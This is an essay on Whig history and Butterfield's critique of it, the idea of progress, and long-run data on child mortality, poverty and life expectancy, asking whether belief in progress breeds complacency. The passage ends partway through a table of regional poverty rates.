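# Whig history, the long-run improvement of human welfare, and the risk of complacency

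## Whig history and the claim of steady improvement

Whig history is a way of writing about the past as progress towards the present, sorting people into those who helped that progress and those who hindered it. The name comes from English party politics, and the historian Herbert Butterfield gave it its critical sense in 1931. People now use it, mostly as a reproach, for similar accounts of any country or subject, including the history of science. The argument also matters outside history departments because living standards have risen a great deal over the past two centuries, and some critics fear that people who see this as the natural course of things will stop looking after whatever caused it.

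### The Whigs and Macaulay

The Whigs and the Tories formed around 1680 in a quarrel over who should be the next king. Charles II had no legitimate children, and his heir was his brother James, a Catholic. The Whigs wanted Parliament to bar James from the throne, while the Tories held that Parliament had no right to alter the line of succession. James became king in 1685, and within four years he had alienated most of the Tories as well. He fled, and Parliament gave the crown to his daughter Mary and her husband, William of Orange, on terms that limited what a monarch could do alone. Both parties helped make this settlement of 1688–89, but the Whigs treated it as their founding event, and for the next century and a half a Whig was, roughly, someone who put the power of Parliament above that of the king.

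Thomas Babington Macaulay (1800–1859) was a Whig member of Parliament and cabinet minister. The first two volumes of his *History of England* appeared in 1848 and went through many editions, and a group of workmen sent him a vote of thanks for writing history they could follow. In the opening pages, which a modern sourcebook titles *The Whig View of British History*, Macaulay promised to show how the settlement after the Revolution of 1688 joined order to freedom and how unprecedented prosperity followed. He wrote that English history over the previous 160 years was "eminently the history of physical, of moral, and of intellectual improvement."

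On the same pages he conceded that growing wealth had produced evils unknown in poorer societies, that imprudence and obstinacy had lost Britain its American colonies, and that Ireland, under "the domination of race over race", remained "a withered and distorted member" of the empire. But he never doubted that the gains outweighed these harms, though a reader in Dublin might have disagreed.

The evidence for that total is mostly in the third chapter, a survey of the country in the year James came to the throne. In *England in 1685* (1905), a school reprint of the chapter, Macaulay left the common people until last and judged their condition chiefly by their wages. Using the wage rates that county magistrates fixed, he reckoned that a farm labourer in 1685 earned about four shillings a week, against twelve to sixteen in the prosperous counties of his own day. The accounts of Greenwich Hospital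 showed a bricklayer's daily pay rising from two shillings and sixpence to four shillings and tenpence over 120 years. Overall, he put money wages in 1685 at no more than half their level in 1848. Beer and meat had become more expensive, but most prices had less than doubled, and sugar, salt, coal, candles, soap and shoes had become cheaper, so the labourer of 1848 could buy more. London's annual death rate also fell, from more than one in 23 in 1685, a year that nobody thought sickly, to one in forty by the 1840s.

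Macaulay also recorded a loss. Before farmers drained and enclosed the commons, poor families living there could keep geese, snare wildfowl and cut turf for fuel at little or no cost, and their descendants could not. He explained why he thought the gains outweighed this. His data are thin by modern standards, since he used a few magistrates' wage scales and one hospital's accounts to represent the whole nation. He also mostly compared two end points, which cannot show how steady the improvement was between them. Still, he argued from evidence, and more carefully than the label "Whig history" suggests.

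At the end of the chapter he asked why people whose lives are getting better keep looking back fondly on the past. He answered that the same impatience with the present makes them idealise their ancestors and work to outdo them: "there is constant improvement precisely because there is constant discontent." He added that a people perfectly satisfied with its condition would stop contriving, labouring and saving for the future. He guessed that in the twentieth century Dorset farm workers might live several years longer, yet feel miserably paid at fifteen shillings a week and long for the days of Queen Victoria.

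The most famous of the Whig historians did not think that England would improve by itself, and he believed that people would make no further progress if they were content. Yet he also hoped that his book would leave readers thankful for how far they had come, and he wrote that nobody correctly informed about the past would take a "morose or desponding view of the present." Readers may not be able to absorb both lessons.

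### The wider idea of progress

Macaulay wrote when a much broader belief in progress was at its height. Plato and Aristotle had expected human affairs to run in cycles, and Augustine had thought history moved in one direction, but towards heaven and only for the elect. The belief that humanity as a whole gets better on earth dates from eighteenth-century Europe, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* (2011). The French writers Turgot and Condorcet, impressed by the success of Newton's physics, argued that scientific discovery and political freedom strengthen each other. In the nineteenth century, Hegel argued that conflict between ideas drove history, while Marx argued that the conflict was between a society's productive resources and its rules of property. Auguste Comte, who coined the word "sociology", explained progress by changes in how people explain the world.

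These thinkers disagreed about how much progress depended on human choice. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer thought it depended very little on choice. He defined evil as a poor fit between a creature and its circumstances, held that all living things gradually adapt to their circumstances, and concluded that evil must disappear. John Stuart Mill thought further improvement was possible but by no means certain, and warned that Europe would stagnate if its institutions silenced its most creative people. After two world wars, the Holocaust and the atomic bomb, most theorists gave up the idea of progress. Theodor Adorno, a German Jewish philosopher in exile, was revolted by the suggestion that the murder of millions could be an interruption in humanity's progress. After decolonisation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, scholars from the former colonies pointed out that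 apologists for empire had used the idea of progress to justify it.

### Five claims that travel together

A progress narrative, meaning any account that joins past events into a story of improvement, can carry several different assertions:

1. Human welfare has improved.
2. It improved steadily.
3. Particular institutions caused the improvement.
4. The improvement will continue.
5. The improvement will continue whatever people do.

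People tend to accept or reject these claims together, which is a mistake. Some of them do imply others. Anyone who thinks improvement will continue regardless must think it will continue, and anyone who calls a rise steady must accept that there was a rise. Otherwise, accepting one claim doesn't commit a person to the rest. A historian can establish from records of deaths and wages that people live better than their ancestors did without knowing what caused the improvement, and even a historian who identifies the cause has not shown that it will keep operating.

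Crediting institutions with past gains is in some tension with believing that improvement will continue whatever people do. If parliaments, courts or public health services produced the gains, people who let those institutions run down should expect to lose some of what they gained. Anyone who holds both beliefs has to assume that institutions maintain themselves, or that something deeper will always supply new ones. It is hard to see what could justify that assumption except a law like Spencer's law of adaptation.

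The inevitability claim is the belief that improvement will continue whatever people do. Conditional progress is the view that improvement is possible but depends on what people do. Mill held this second view, and Macaulay more or less did too, judging by his remarks about discontent.

### The example of child survival

The fall in child mortality is one of the clearest improvements in human welfare in history. Deaths of young children make a good test because almost nobody disputes that fewer of them is better. The usual measure is under-five mortality, the probability that a newborn will die before age five, expressed per 1,000 live births. In *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled*, an analysis for the anti-poverty campaign ONE, Parrou and Kraus (2026) put the share of children who died before age five at more than two in five in 1800, nearly one in four in 1950,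 one in 11 in 1990 and one in 27 in 2024.

Child mortality did not fall steadily. It took 150 years to fall from two in five to one in four, and only forty more to reach one in eleven. Progress has slowed recently. According to UNICEF's summary *Child survival*, the global rate fell by 3.9 per cent a year between 2000 and 2015, fast enough to halve in about 18 years, but by only 1.5 per cent a year from 2015 to 2024, a pace at which halving takes about 46 years. Rates also differ widely between countries. In Norway 2.5 children in every 1,000 die before their fifth birthday, while in Chad about one in ten does, which Parrou and Kraus compare to the odds in Norway a little over a century ago.

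Parrou and Kraus attribute the improvement to two centuries of deliberate work, including trained help at births, clean water, antibiotics, enough food, and vaccines, which by one estimate saved 154 million lives in fifty years. They point to Rwanda, which trained 58,000 community health workers, four to a village. Under-five mortality there has fallen from 184 to 38 per 1,000 since 2000. Rwanda was also recovering from genocide and growing richer in those years, so the before-and-after comparison alone doesn't show how much the health workers contributed, though they probably contributed something.

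The number of children who die in the coming years seems to depend heavily on choices. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) has three scenarios for the years before 2030. If current trends continue, 27.3 million more children will die before their fifth birthday. If every country meets the United Nations target for child survival, the number is 19.1 million, and if every country matched the average death rate of rich countries, it would be 9.9 million. These calculations from assumed death rates give a sense of how much the outcome could still vary, though the last scenario is a benchmark that nobody expects the world to reach by 2030.

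Even the direction of change is less certain than the long decline in child deaths suggests. In December 2025 the Gates Foundation's *Three takeaways from the 2025 Goalkeepers Report* (2025) included a projection that deaths would rise that year, to 4.8 million, for the first time in a generation. (This figure and UNICEF's 4.9 million for 2024 come from different series and should not be compared.) Newer projections cited by Parrou and Kraus, which allow for deep cuts in health aid, show the decline barely continuing. All three organisations campaign or raise money for child health and have an obvious interest in stressing that results depend on funding. Their account of causes therefore needs some care, but their interest gives little reason to doubt the death rates.

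A person can therefore consistently believe that child survival has improved beyond anything earlier generations knew and deny that it will keep improving regardless of what people do. Mortality kept falling even through the slowdown, which a defender of the inevitability claim might cite as support, but parents, nurses and governments were working to reduce it the whole time. The record contains no long period in which the whole world stopped trying, so nobody can infer from it what would happen then.

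### Other measures of welfare

Child mortality is only one measure of progress, and much of the dispute over progress depends on which measure a writer picks. GDP per person is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, divided by its population. Purchasing power parity (PPP) is an exchange rate that adjusts incomes for price differences between countries, so that a dollar buys about the same amount in Lagos as in Chicago. The international poverty line is the World Bank's threshold for extreme poverty. It has been $3 a day in 2021 prices since 2025, and many earlier studies used $1.90 in 2011 prices. A basic-needs poverty line is instead based on the cost of the cheapest adequate diet, housing, fuel and clothing in a given place and year, so the same family can be poor by one line and not by the other. Life expectancy at birth is the average number of years newborns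 would live if the death rates at every age in their birth year applied throughout their lives. Deaths in infancy lower this average considerably, so a life expectancy of 35 does not mean that adults usually died at 35.

### The question

Even if the favourable reading of these measures is broadly right, believing it could lead people to act badly. Someone who learns that children used to die in great numbers and now seldom do might assume that the trend will continue without effort, and vote to cut the vaccination budget. This is complacency, which means doing less to maintain a good outcome because it seems secure. Complacent people neglect upkeep, the continuing effort, money and attention that an institution needs to keep working. This voter is right about the past but wrong to infer that things will improve whatever they do. How often people make that inference is an empirical question,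 and it is easy to guess wrong. The same history might instead teach someone that effort works and that more of it is worth making, as Kant thought it could.

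## The historians' objection to reading the past as progress

Many professional historians distrust histories of progress because they think such histories get the past wrong, an objection separate from any worry about complacency. The classic statement of their case is Butterfield's *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), a book of about 130 pages by a young Cambridge historian. William Cronon, then president of the American Historical Association, wrote in a 2012 column for its members that few journals reviewed the book and that it became required reading only after a reprint in 1950. Butterfield hardly named his targets. The historian E. H. Carr joked that he mentioned one Whig, Charles James Fox, who was no historian, and one historian, Lord Acton, who was no Whig. But Butterfield was attacking a habit of mind that he thought any historian could fall into, whatever his politics.

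### How the present gets into the past

Butterfield accepted that, in a sense, nobody can avoid studying the past from a later time, but he objected to studying it with "direct and perpetual reference to the present". A historian of the sixteenth century who keeps the twentieth always in mind will compare the two directly and skip the four hundred years between them.

When historians judge the past by the present, people who resemble us look like allies and the rest look like obstacles. In English history, the allies were usually Protestants and Whigs, and the obstacles were Catholics and Tories. This division gives historians a simple rule for deciding whom to write about.

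A general history has to leave out most of what specialists know, which Butterfield called abridgement, so the Whig historian needs a rule for choosing what to keep. He leaves out whatever has no evident bearing on the present, and so loses the accidents, the compromises and most of what the losing side contributed. Butterfield asked his readers to imagine two surveys of the same centuries, one keeping what mattered at the time and the other keeping what matters now. The second would be simpler and would also give a different account of those centuries.

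The people and events that remain form a line, each a little more like us than the one before. One such line runs from Martin Luther through a long succession of Whigs to modern liberty. Butterfield called this line "merely a mental trick", but the historian who drew it forgets that he did and begins to treat it as a chain of causes.

The Whig historian then concludes from his finished story that history has always been moving towards liberty. His argument is circular, because he used the idea of progress to choose what went into the story. Similarly, if a man includes only his direct ancestors in his family tree, every marriage in it will lead to him. New research doesn't easily correct the problem, because writers fit each finding into the old story. Butterfield complained that they acknowledge Luther was of course a medieval man, then go on describing him as a modern one.

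### Luther and religious liberty

Luther is Butterfield's most developed example. Luther's quarrel with the Pope began the Protestant Reformation in 1517. His resemblance to modern champions of liberty is easy to see, since he defied an authority that claimed control over belief and for a time put forward some principles of freedom. According to Butterfield, the Whig historian asks, "To whom must we be grateful for our religious liberty?", and Luther is the obvious answer.

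A historian who has studied the sixteenth century closely is more likely to ask why people then were so ready to persecute. Butterfield doubted that anyone who could not explain this was competent to explain how liberty arose. His own explanation was that Luther, Calvin and the popes all believed that a society must rest on one true religion. Nearly everyone regarded serious religious error as blasphemy, and rulers could not imagine keeping order with two churches in one country. Butterfield wrote that one might even argue that Luther rebelled because he found the popes too lax.

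People who thought like this were bound to fight once the church split. A century of wars followed, and although religion was not their only cause, it made them fiercer and harder to settle. Neither side could destroy the other, so governments had to find a way for both to live in the same country. Elizabeth I of England tried to make a single church broad enough for everybody. In France, Catherine de' Medici was willing to put up with a Protestant minority as a sort of state within the state, and a party called the Politiques held that persecution was right in principle but not worth wrecking the kingdom for. At first, many people thought of toleration as a truce until the church could reunite. But the Protestants kept splitting into sects. As minorities, they had long pleaded for freedom of conscience, and they could hardly go on persecuting one another while Rome threatened them all. Some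 of them decided only later that toleration was right in itself.

Butterfield argued that liberty came about because the Reformation had been so disastrous for it. Luther had wanted a more thoroughly religious society, and Butterfield thought that if the Protestants and Catholics of Luther's time could come back, they would unite in deploring "this strange mad modern world". He pointed out that where Calvinists had a place to themselves, in Geneva and New England, they did not produce the liberty that Whig historians credit to Calvinism. He thought people who were grateful for the English Puritans should also be grateful that the Puritans spent so long in a minority.

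The remark about Geneva is the best evidence in the argument, because it compares people with the same doctrine and different amounts of power. Butterfield also suggested, judging by the Europe of Erasmus and Machiavelli, that freedom of thought might have come more easily without Luther. This claim is weaker, because nobody can observe a sixteenth century without Luther. He also seems to have chosen Erasmus and Machiavelli because they appeal to a modern reader, which is the habit he was attacking.

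Even if liberty would not have come without Luther, he does not necessarily deserve the credit for it. Butterfield granted that much in the modern world would have gone differently without Luther, but said the same of Columbus, whom nobody holds responsible for modern America. He compared dividing such credit to splitting the price of a suit bought in 1930 among the weavers and the inventors of the spinning jenny and the steam engine. The comparison is apt because when a result needs several things at once, removing any one of them removes the whole result. Each would then get full credit, and the shares would add up to far more than 100 per cent. A historian can therefore show that something was necessary and still have no way to tell how much of the outcome it caused.

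### The whole past and the whole present

Butterfield proposed a network of causes in place of the line from Luther to liberty. He thought the only safe thing a historian can say about causes is that the whole of the past produced the whole of the present, and he admitted that even this was an assumption. In his view, change comes from clashes between people who want different things, and often produces a result neither side wanted. He thought the British constitution consisted of compromises that quarrels between Whigs and Tories had forced on both, whereas in the Whig version, generations of Whigs had saved it from generations of Tories.

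Butterfield did not mean literally that everything in the past caused everything in the present, which would make it impossible to learn from history which institutions to look after. In his own account of toleration, he identified a cause, the presence of two strong churches in one society, and followed its effects over several generations. He distrusted causal claims that span long periods, because he thought historians could trace consequences with some probability from one generation to the next, but that after that the consequences merge with the results of everything else. This is a serious problem for crediting modern prosperity to Magna Carta, but a small one for crediting a recent fall in measles deaths to vaccination.

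Butterfield also warned against the opposite mistake. A historian who detects a deep trend beneath events may conclude that Luther made no difference and that the same things would have happened anyway. Butterfield considered this a worse heresy than the Whigs' because it makes everyone's actions insignificant. He therefore did not support the claim that progress is inevitable. He wrote that history contributes to the idea of progress by showing "how crooked and perverse the ways of progress are", and he was not certain that progress would always come back once it had gone astray.

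Past recoveries are less reassuring than they seem. Butterfield observed that later generations make the best of whatever they inherit, provided that a disaster has not wiped them out. A Whig historian then sees the useful adjustments and forgets the people who suffered. The proviso matters because only societies that survived their mistakes can write histories of recovery.

According to the historian of science Nick Jardine (2003), in *Whigs and Stories*, Butterfield attacked Whig history partly because it made people complacent about British institutions. Butterfield hoped that readers who saw how much their present arrangements owed to chance would be less inclined to think them permanent.

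### Butterfield's own Whiggery

Butterfield did not always follow his own advice. Paul Gottfried points out in *Two Cheers for Partisan History*, published in *The American Conservative*, that Butterfield told historians to avoid value judgements but wrote about religious fanaticism with evident outrage. Butterfield also still told a story of progress when he described constitutional government and religious liberty as the joint achievement of Whigs and Tories, "assisting in spite of themselves".

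Butterfield's next book on the subject, *The Englishman and His History* (1944), praised the Whig tradition for giving England gradual reform in place of revolution. Carr took this for a wartime change of heart, but Butterfield retorted that he had written the passages long before. Jardine thinks Butterfield still considered Whig history bad history but had come to believe that it had done English politics good by encouraging moderation.

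Haughton (2025), in *Dispelling 'das Herbert Butterfieldproblem'*, denies that there was much to reconcile. On his reading, the 1931 book already held that progress comes from rival parties acting on one another, and Butterfield's real targets were historians who gave one party all the credit. If progress needs opponents who can clash and compromise, politicians have to maintain the conditions for that, and a party convinced that history is on its side may destroy those conditions. Haughton is probably right that Butterfield never doubted that liberty was a gain, since Butterfield wrote of it as something to be grateful for and argued only about whom to thank. The sense of direction that Haughton also sees in the 1931 book is harder to find, given how much Butterfield leaves to accident. Either way, the most famous critic of Whig history believed in something close to conditional progress.

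He also made his opponents look more dominant than they were. Jardine notes that by 1931 other historians had been attacking the Whig account of the constitution for some forty years. Even in Victorian Britain, writers combined belief in steady progress with ideas of decline, cycles and sudden breaks, sometimes in the same work. Macaulay, in an essay of 1828, confined lasting progress to the civilisation that grew up in Europe after the victory of Christianity and the barbarian invasions, and thought that the ancient world had stagnated. Acton, lecturing at Cambridge in 1895, called constant progress the characteristic fact of modern history but did not extend the claim to earlier ages. To some extent, then, critics invented the single Whig doctrine of improvement through all the centuries.

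### Whether historians can leave the present behind

Presentism is the usual name for letting present-day ideas, values or knowledge shape an account of the past. Historians mostly use the word as a criticism, but it covers several practices, including some they could not work without.

Ashplant and Wilson (1988), in *Present-Centred History and the Problem of Historical Knowledge*, argued that Whig history arises because historians must start from the concepts and perceptions of their own time. This cause is more basic than a wish to celebrate the present, so good intentions alone will not remove it. But they rejected the conclusion that all accounts of the past are equally good, because historians can still read their sources more or less reliably. They mention a rule of the historian Geoffrey Elton's that comes close to their own method, which is to ask how and why any piece of evidence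 came into existence.

In *In Defense of Presentism*, the philosopher David Hull (1979) tried to separate harmful kinds of presentism from harmless ones. It is a mistake to assume that Darwin's "gemmule" meant what "gene" means to geneticists now, or to blame him for lacking the modern idea. But a historian may use modern astronomy to date an old document that mentions an eclipse, because this does not imply that its writer knew modern astronomy. Historians also write for living readers. Some objected to using "biologist" for anyone who worked before 1802, when Lamarck coined the word. Hull could not see how avoiding the word would help, and he thought the same reasoning would require historians to write about Greek science in classical Greek.

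Cronon based his argument on Butterfield's own remark that history becomes "more whig in proportion as it becomes more abridged". He gave Whig history qualified approval, reasoning that some Whiggishness is inescapable because all history is abridged and readers outside the profession want to know how the past led to the present. Historians can still avoid its worst faults if they recognize that people in the past had their own purposes, describe the turns history took on the way to the present, and judge nobody by standards that would seem unfair if future historians applied them to us.

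These are good replies to anyone who wants historians to forget what they know, but Butterfield did not ask for that in his more careful passages, so his main charge stands. A historian may take her question from the present as long as the answer could have come out differently. She probably asks whether more children survive now than in 1700 because she cares about children now, but she could still find from the burial registers that they don't. Asking which heroes brought us liberty doesn't meet this condition, because she would already be assuming that heroes brought it.

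### Who was right in the history of science

Historians of science were especially keen to adopt Butterfield's vocabulary. Jardine traced its arrival in their field to a conference in 1961, where the historian Peter Laslett questioned whether science had even existed as a distinct activity in the seventeenth century. By the mid-1970s "Whiggish" was a standard insult, and its meaning had shifted towards applying modern categories to people who lacked them, as when someone writes of Aristotle's "biology". Jardine thinks this shift turned Butterfield's serious questions into quibbles over words. He adds that a complete ban on later knowledge would paralyse historians, who could not diagnose the diseases of people long dead, test most of their sources for reliability, or even describe a change, since to describe its beginning they have to know what was still missing.

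The physicist Steven Weinberg went further and defended Whig history of science in The New York Review of Books in 2015. He argued that time has shown that Copernicus was right about the solar system and the followers of Ptolemy were wrong, whereas nobody can say who was right in the history of art. He did not want historians to reward correct guesses. Democritus proposed around 400 BC that matter consists of atoms, but Weinberg gives him no credit for advancing the methods of science, because nobody in the ancient world could have confirmed the idea. Ptolemy put the earth in the wrong place, but he saw that a theory's numerical predictions must match observation. Weinberg is interested in how people learned to learn about the world, and he thinks historians can recognise that progress only if they know which methods worked.

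Some months earlier the science writer Philip Ball (2015), in *How to Do History (and How Not To)*, had accused Weinberg of misreading his opponents. Hardly any historian denies that Einstein's theory of gravity improved on Newton's. Historians study phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, to understand how intelligent people came to believe in it. A belief can be reasonable on the evidence of its day and still be false, and someone who records only that it was false learns little about how people came to replace it.

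Arthur Silverstein, an emeritus professor at Johns Hopkins, raised a different problem in a letter to The New York Review of Books, which is that present knowledge also changes. Paul Ehrlich, who shared the Nobel Prize in 1908, proposed that cells make antibodies spontaneously and carry them on their surfaces, and that contact with a germ or toxin stimulates the cells to make more. Experimenters then raised antibodies against so many substances, including newly invented ones, that it seemed impossible for the body to have them all ready in advance, and immunologists gave up the theory. Between the 1920s and the 1960s, Silverstein wrote, any Whig historian would have declared Ehrlich wrong. Then Macfarlane Burnet proposed substantially the same theory, which immunologists now accept. Weinberg replied that some verdicts will stand. Einstein showed that Newton's laws are approximations, but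 this didn't make Newton's work a mistake or revive the rival physics of Descartes. Both men seem right about their own examples, and the reliability of a verdict on the past depends on the reliability of the present knowledge used to reach it.

Robert Crease reported that more than 500 people came to hear Weinberg argue the matter with historians at a physics meeting in Baltimore in 2016. David Wootton, a historian at York, agreed that progress in science is real and that historians should explain it: "if that is Whig history then I too am a Whig historian." But he thought Weinberg made science look like steady accumulation, when scientists have periodically discarded what they had. Weinberg had suggested that Copernicus was moved by the beauty of his system, but Jamil Ragep of McGill University said Copernicus wanted to get rid of the equant, a device of Ptolemy's that had a planet moving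 evenly around a point other than the centre of its circle, and that this had nothing to do with putting the sun in the middle. Weinberg answered that he cared about how progress happens, and that Galileo had not worried about the equant.

Ragep's Copernicus is much like Butterfield's Luther. We now know that Copernicus was right about the planets, but this does not show that he was trying to do what later astronomers did, or that he had their reasons. Knowing how things turned out helps a historian decide who was right, but it can easily mislead her about why people acted as they did.

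### How far the objection reaches

Progress in human welfare is harder to judge than progress in astronomy, but easier to judge than progress in religion. Butterfield argued that time cannot prove Luther right against the Pope, because the secular modern world vindicates neither man's ideal. Anyone who calls that world an improvement is using a standard that both would have rejected. This is a problem for histories of religious or political liberty, but much less of one for histories of child survival, because parents in 1500 also wanted their children to live. In *On Progress and Historical Change* (2016), the historian Ada Palmer is very wary of stories that divide the past into heroes and villains, but she includes the eradication of smallpox in a process "difficult to call by any name but progress."

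The objection weakens the stories that people build on such facts. It undermines the claim that a hero, party or institution brought about an improvement if the only evidence is that they resembled us or ended up on the winning side. It also gives reason to doubt that an improvement was steady, because a writer who shortens the story is apt to leave out the setbacks. But it does not rule out finding causes, and the comparison between Calvinists in power and Calvinists out of power is the sort of evidence that a better causal argument would use.

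Unlike a story, a yearly series of the share of children who died before the age of five can be compiled without choosing heroes or deciding who was fighting for the future. The share could also have risen instead of falling. But somebody chose which series to draw, and that choice can bring back the selectivity that historians object to in Whig history.

The choice of start date can make a chart misleading. If wages stand at 100 in ordinary years and fall to 60 in a famine, a chart that runs from the famine to an ordinary year will show a rise of two-thirds, even though wages in ordinary years have not risen.

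The choice of indicator can matter as much. No wage series includes what poor families lost with the commons, so Macaulay had to mention it separately. In the more extreme case of the Black Death, wages in England rose afterward because so many workers had died, so the plague would count as progress by wages alone but as a catastrophe by life expectancy.

Whether the past looks like progress also depends on which population is counted. Macaulay's figures were for England, and he published them while famine was killing about a million people in Ireland. A world average includes everyone, but it can improve while conditions in some countries get worse.

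Still, these choices are much easier to check than the ones in a story. Anyone with the data can start the chart in another year, try another measure or look at another country, and see whether the trend keeps the same direction. Child mortality was lower at each date Parrou and Kraus gave than at the one before, so the trend is downward whichever of those dates the chart starts from. Poverty trends are more sensitive to such choices, which is why scholars argue about whether poverty charts should begin in 1820.

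## The case that human welfare has greatly improved

The best-known defenders of progress today rely on such data series. Hans Rosling, a Swedish professor of global health who died in 2017, co-founded Gapminder, which compiles statistics on world development, and co-wrote *Factfulness* (2018). The economist Angus Deaton, who won the Nobel Prize in 2015, wrote *The Great Escape* (2013). Max Roser founded Our World in Data, a website of long-run statistics, and the psychologist Steven Pinker used many of its charts in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). All four hold that life has become far better for most people since about 1800, and that no earlier society achieved a comparable and lasting improvement.

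They also think that most people don't know this. In 2017 Gapminder asked about 12,000 people in 14 countries whether the share of the world living in extreme poverty had nearly doubled, stayed about the same or nearly halved over the previous twenty years. It had nearly halved, but 7 per cent chose that answer, fewer than the third expected from random guessing. Pinker, whom some critics accuse of encouraging complacency, partly blames the news, because disasters happen in a day and improvements take decades. He repeats Roser's remark that newspapers could have reported every day for 25 years that 137,000 people had left extreme poverty since the day before. Current data give a lower figure. The World Bank's *Poverty* page shows the number of extremely poor people falling from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, an average of about 113,000 a day, though the fall has been much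 slower in the past decade.

### Why incomes stayed low before 1800

The usual explanation of the long stagnation before 1800 goes back to the English clergyman Thomas Malthus, who argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that population tends to outgrow the food supply. Suppose a valley feeds 1,000 people and a better plough raises the harvest by a fifth. At first everyone eats a fifth more. Couples marry earlier, fewer infants die, and the population grows. But the valley's land is limited, so each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the last, and food per person falls. The population stops growing once food per person returns to its original level and births only match deaths. By then the valley has more than 1,200 people, with the same standard of living as before the better plough.

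Population figures fit this account. In a note to Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019), Roser put world population growth at only 0.04 per cent a year between 10,000 BCE and 1700. Over nearly twelve thousand years, even that rate multiplies a population about a hundredfold. People had evidently learned to get far more food from the land, yet most were still poor. The mechanism also works in reverse, which explains why English wages rose after the Black Death reduced the population.

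In the Malthusian account, income per person settles at the level where births equal deaths. That level is higher where people marry late or where disease kills many of them, so one society could stay richer than another for centuries, and not everyone had to live on the edge of starvation. But ordinary incomes could not keep rising unless output grew faster than population for generations or people had fewer children. Since 1800 both have happened in most of the world, so the theory stopped being true soon after Malthus published it.

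Malthus concluded that some people must always suffer from want because, in the lottery of life, they "have drawn a blank." Roser used the example of Sweden to answer him in Our World in Data's *The history of the end of poverty has just begun* (2022). Two centuries ago, close to nine in ten Swedes could not afford a tiny space to live in, a little heating and enough food to avoid malnutrition. By 1920 the share had fallen to about a third. Sweden's own poverty line is now about $30 a day, many times higher than any line for extreme poverty, and only about 15 per cent of Swedes live on less.

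### Longer lives

Statistics on the deaths of children under five go back only to the eighteenth century, but skeletons provide much older evidence. Archaeologists can tell a child from an adult but usually cannot tell whether a child died at four or at six, so Roser counted all deaths before about age 15.

Sweden founded the first national office for population statistics in 1749, and in its early records 40 per cent of children died before 15. The share was about 45 per cent in France and about half in Bavaria. Skeletons from the Nasca valley in Peru, about two thousand years old, and from an Iron Age burial site on Mallorca suggest that about half of children died there too. The researchers Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson, who collected most of these estimates, found an average of 49 per cent in 17 hunter-gatherer societies, nearly all of them modern. Today about 4 per cent of the world's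 children die before 15, with rates ranging from about 0.3 per cent in several countries to 15 per cent in Niger.

A few burial sites cannot represent all of humanity, and modern hunter-gatherers often live on poor land that their ancestors might have avoided. But the errors probably make the past look safer than it was, because small bones decay quickly and clerks often failed to record babies who died soon after birth. Roser also offered a check that does not rely on skeletons. If couples have six children on average and the population does not grow, only about two of the six become parents. Some of the other four may have grown up and stayed childless, but it is hard to account for all of them without many early deaths.

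Roser, one of the best-known optimists, concluded that "progress is not natural. It is hard." People tried for thousands of generations without making lasting progress. Some parents in past societies went to great lengths to save their children, and European surgeons bled their patients for almost two thousand years, which did harm and no good. This history is evidence against the claim that progress is inevitable.

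World life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900. HumanProgress, a website of the libertarian Cato Institute, puts the average in 1820 at about 30 years. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* page gives 32 years for 1900 and 73 for 2023. Part of the increase comes from fewer infant deaths, but life expectancy has also risen at every other age. By 2023 the world had almost made up the loss from the pandemic. The World Health Organization's latest estimates, reported in Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026), are 73.4 years for 2019 and 73.3 for 2023. The *All countries* table from INED, the French demographic institute, gives a United Nations projection of 73.8 years for 2026.

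The poorest regions have shared in these gains. According to Our World in Data, average child mortality in Africa was lower in 2018 than it was in Europe in 1950.

The older figures are reconstructions. Our World in Data relies on the historian James Riley for regional life expectancy before 1950, and he drew on more than 700 sources. Its long series on child mortality starts with Gapminder's estimates, which combine sources that used different methods. Gapminder warns that this often leaves large uncertainty. According to Our World in Data's *Child mortality rate* page, Gapminder combined the sources anyway because people otherwise tend to get the big picture "absolutely wrong". Our World in Data leaves out the entries that Gapminder labelled "Guesstimate".

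Literacy has risen too. By the usual estimates, roughly one adult in eight could read and write in 1820, and nearly nine in ten can now. For the early years, historians often have to rely on whether brides and grooms signed the marriage register or made a mark. This test is crude, but its errors are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

### Counting the poor since 1820

Poverty is harder to measure than death because someone has to decide who counts as poor. Several economists, including Deaton, have objected to the World Bank's single international poverty line because the same number of dollars, even after the PPP adjustment, may not buy the same standard of living in every country and year. In *Global extreme poverty*, a 2021 OECD chapter, the economic historian Michail Moatsos instead calculated a separate basic-needs poverty line for each country and year. A World Bank commission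 led by the economist Tony Atkinson had recommended this approach as a complement to the Bank's own.

Moatsos built each line in four steps:

1. He found the cheapest diet that supplied 2,100 kilocalories, 50 grams of protein and 34 grams of fat a day. The prices came from the International Labour Organization, which from 1924 to 2008 collected the October prices of foods that working families bought. A technique called linear programming picked out the combination of foods that met all three requirements at the lowest cost.
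2. People who live on that diet lack vitamins and minerals. The economist Robert Allen had worked out how much more a "basic diet" with some iron, folate, vitamin C and other nutrients cost in 2011, and Moatsos raised his food costs in the same proportion.
3. He added housing, clothing and heating, again using proportions from Allen's results.
4. For years without food prices, he moved the line up or down with the country's general price index. This assumes that food prices and other prices rise at about the same rate, which he calls a strong assumption.

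He then worked out how many people fell below each line. From about 1980 he could use the World Bank's collection of household surveys, and for the three decades before that he relied largely on other national surveys. For earlier years he often had only a country's average income, which he projected backwards from the surveys using consumption or GDP, and its Gini index. The Gini index measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it.

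To estimate a poverty rate from these two numbers, Moatsos assumed that incomes follow a log-normal curve, in which most people earn less than the average and a few earn far more. If average income is $2 a day, the poverty line is $1.90 and the Gini index is 0.5, this curve puts about two-thirds of the population below the line. If everyone's income doubles, the share drops to 38 per cent. A moderate error in average income can therefore greatly change the estimated poverty rate.

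By this method, 76 per cent of the world's people lived in extreme poverty in 1820 and 10 per cent in 2018. The rate took until 1955 to fall below half. It fell below 30 per cent in 1997 and below 20 per cent in 2005. The regions followed very different paths, as these figures from Moatsos show:

| Share in extreme poverty (%) | 1820 | 1900 | 1950 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 73 | 41 | 21 | 1 |
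| Eastern Europe and former Soviet Union | 91 | 43 | 19 | 2 |
| United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | 55 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
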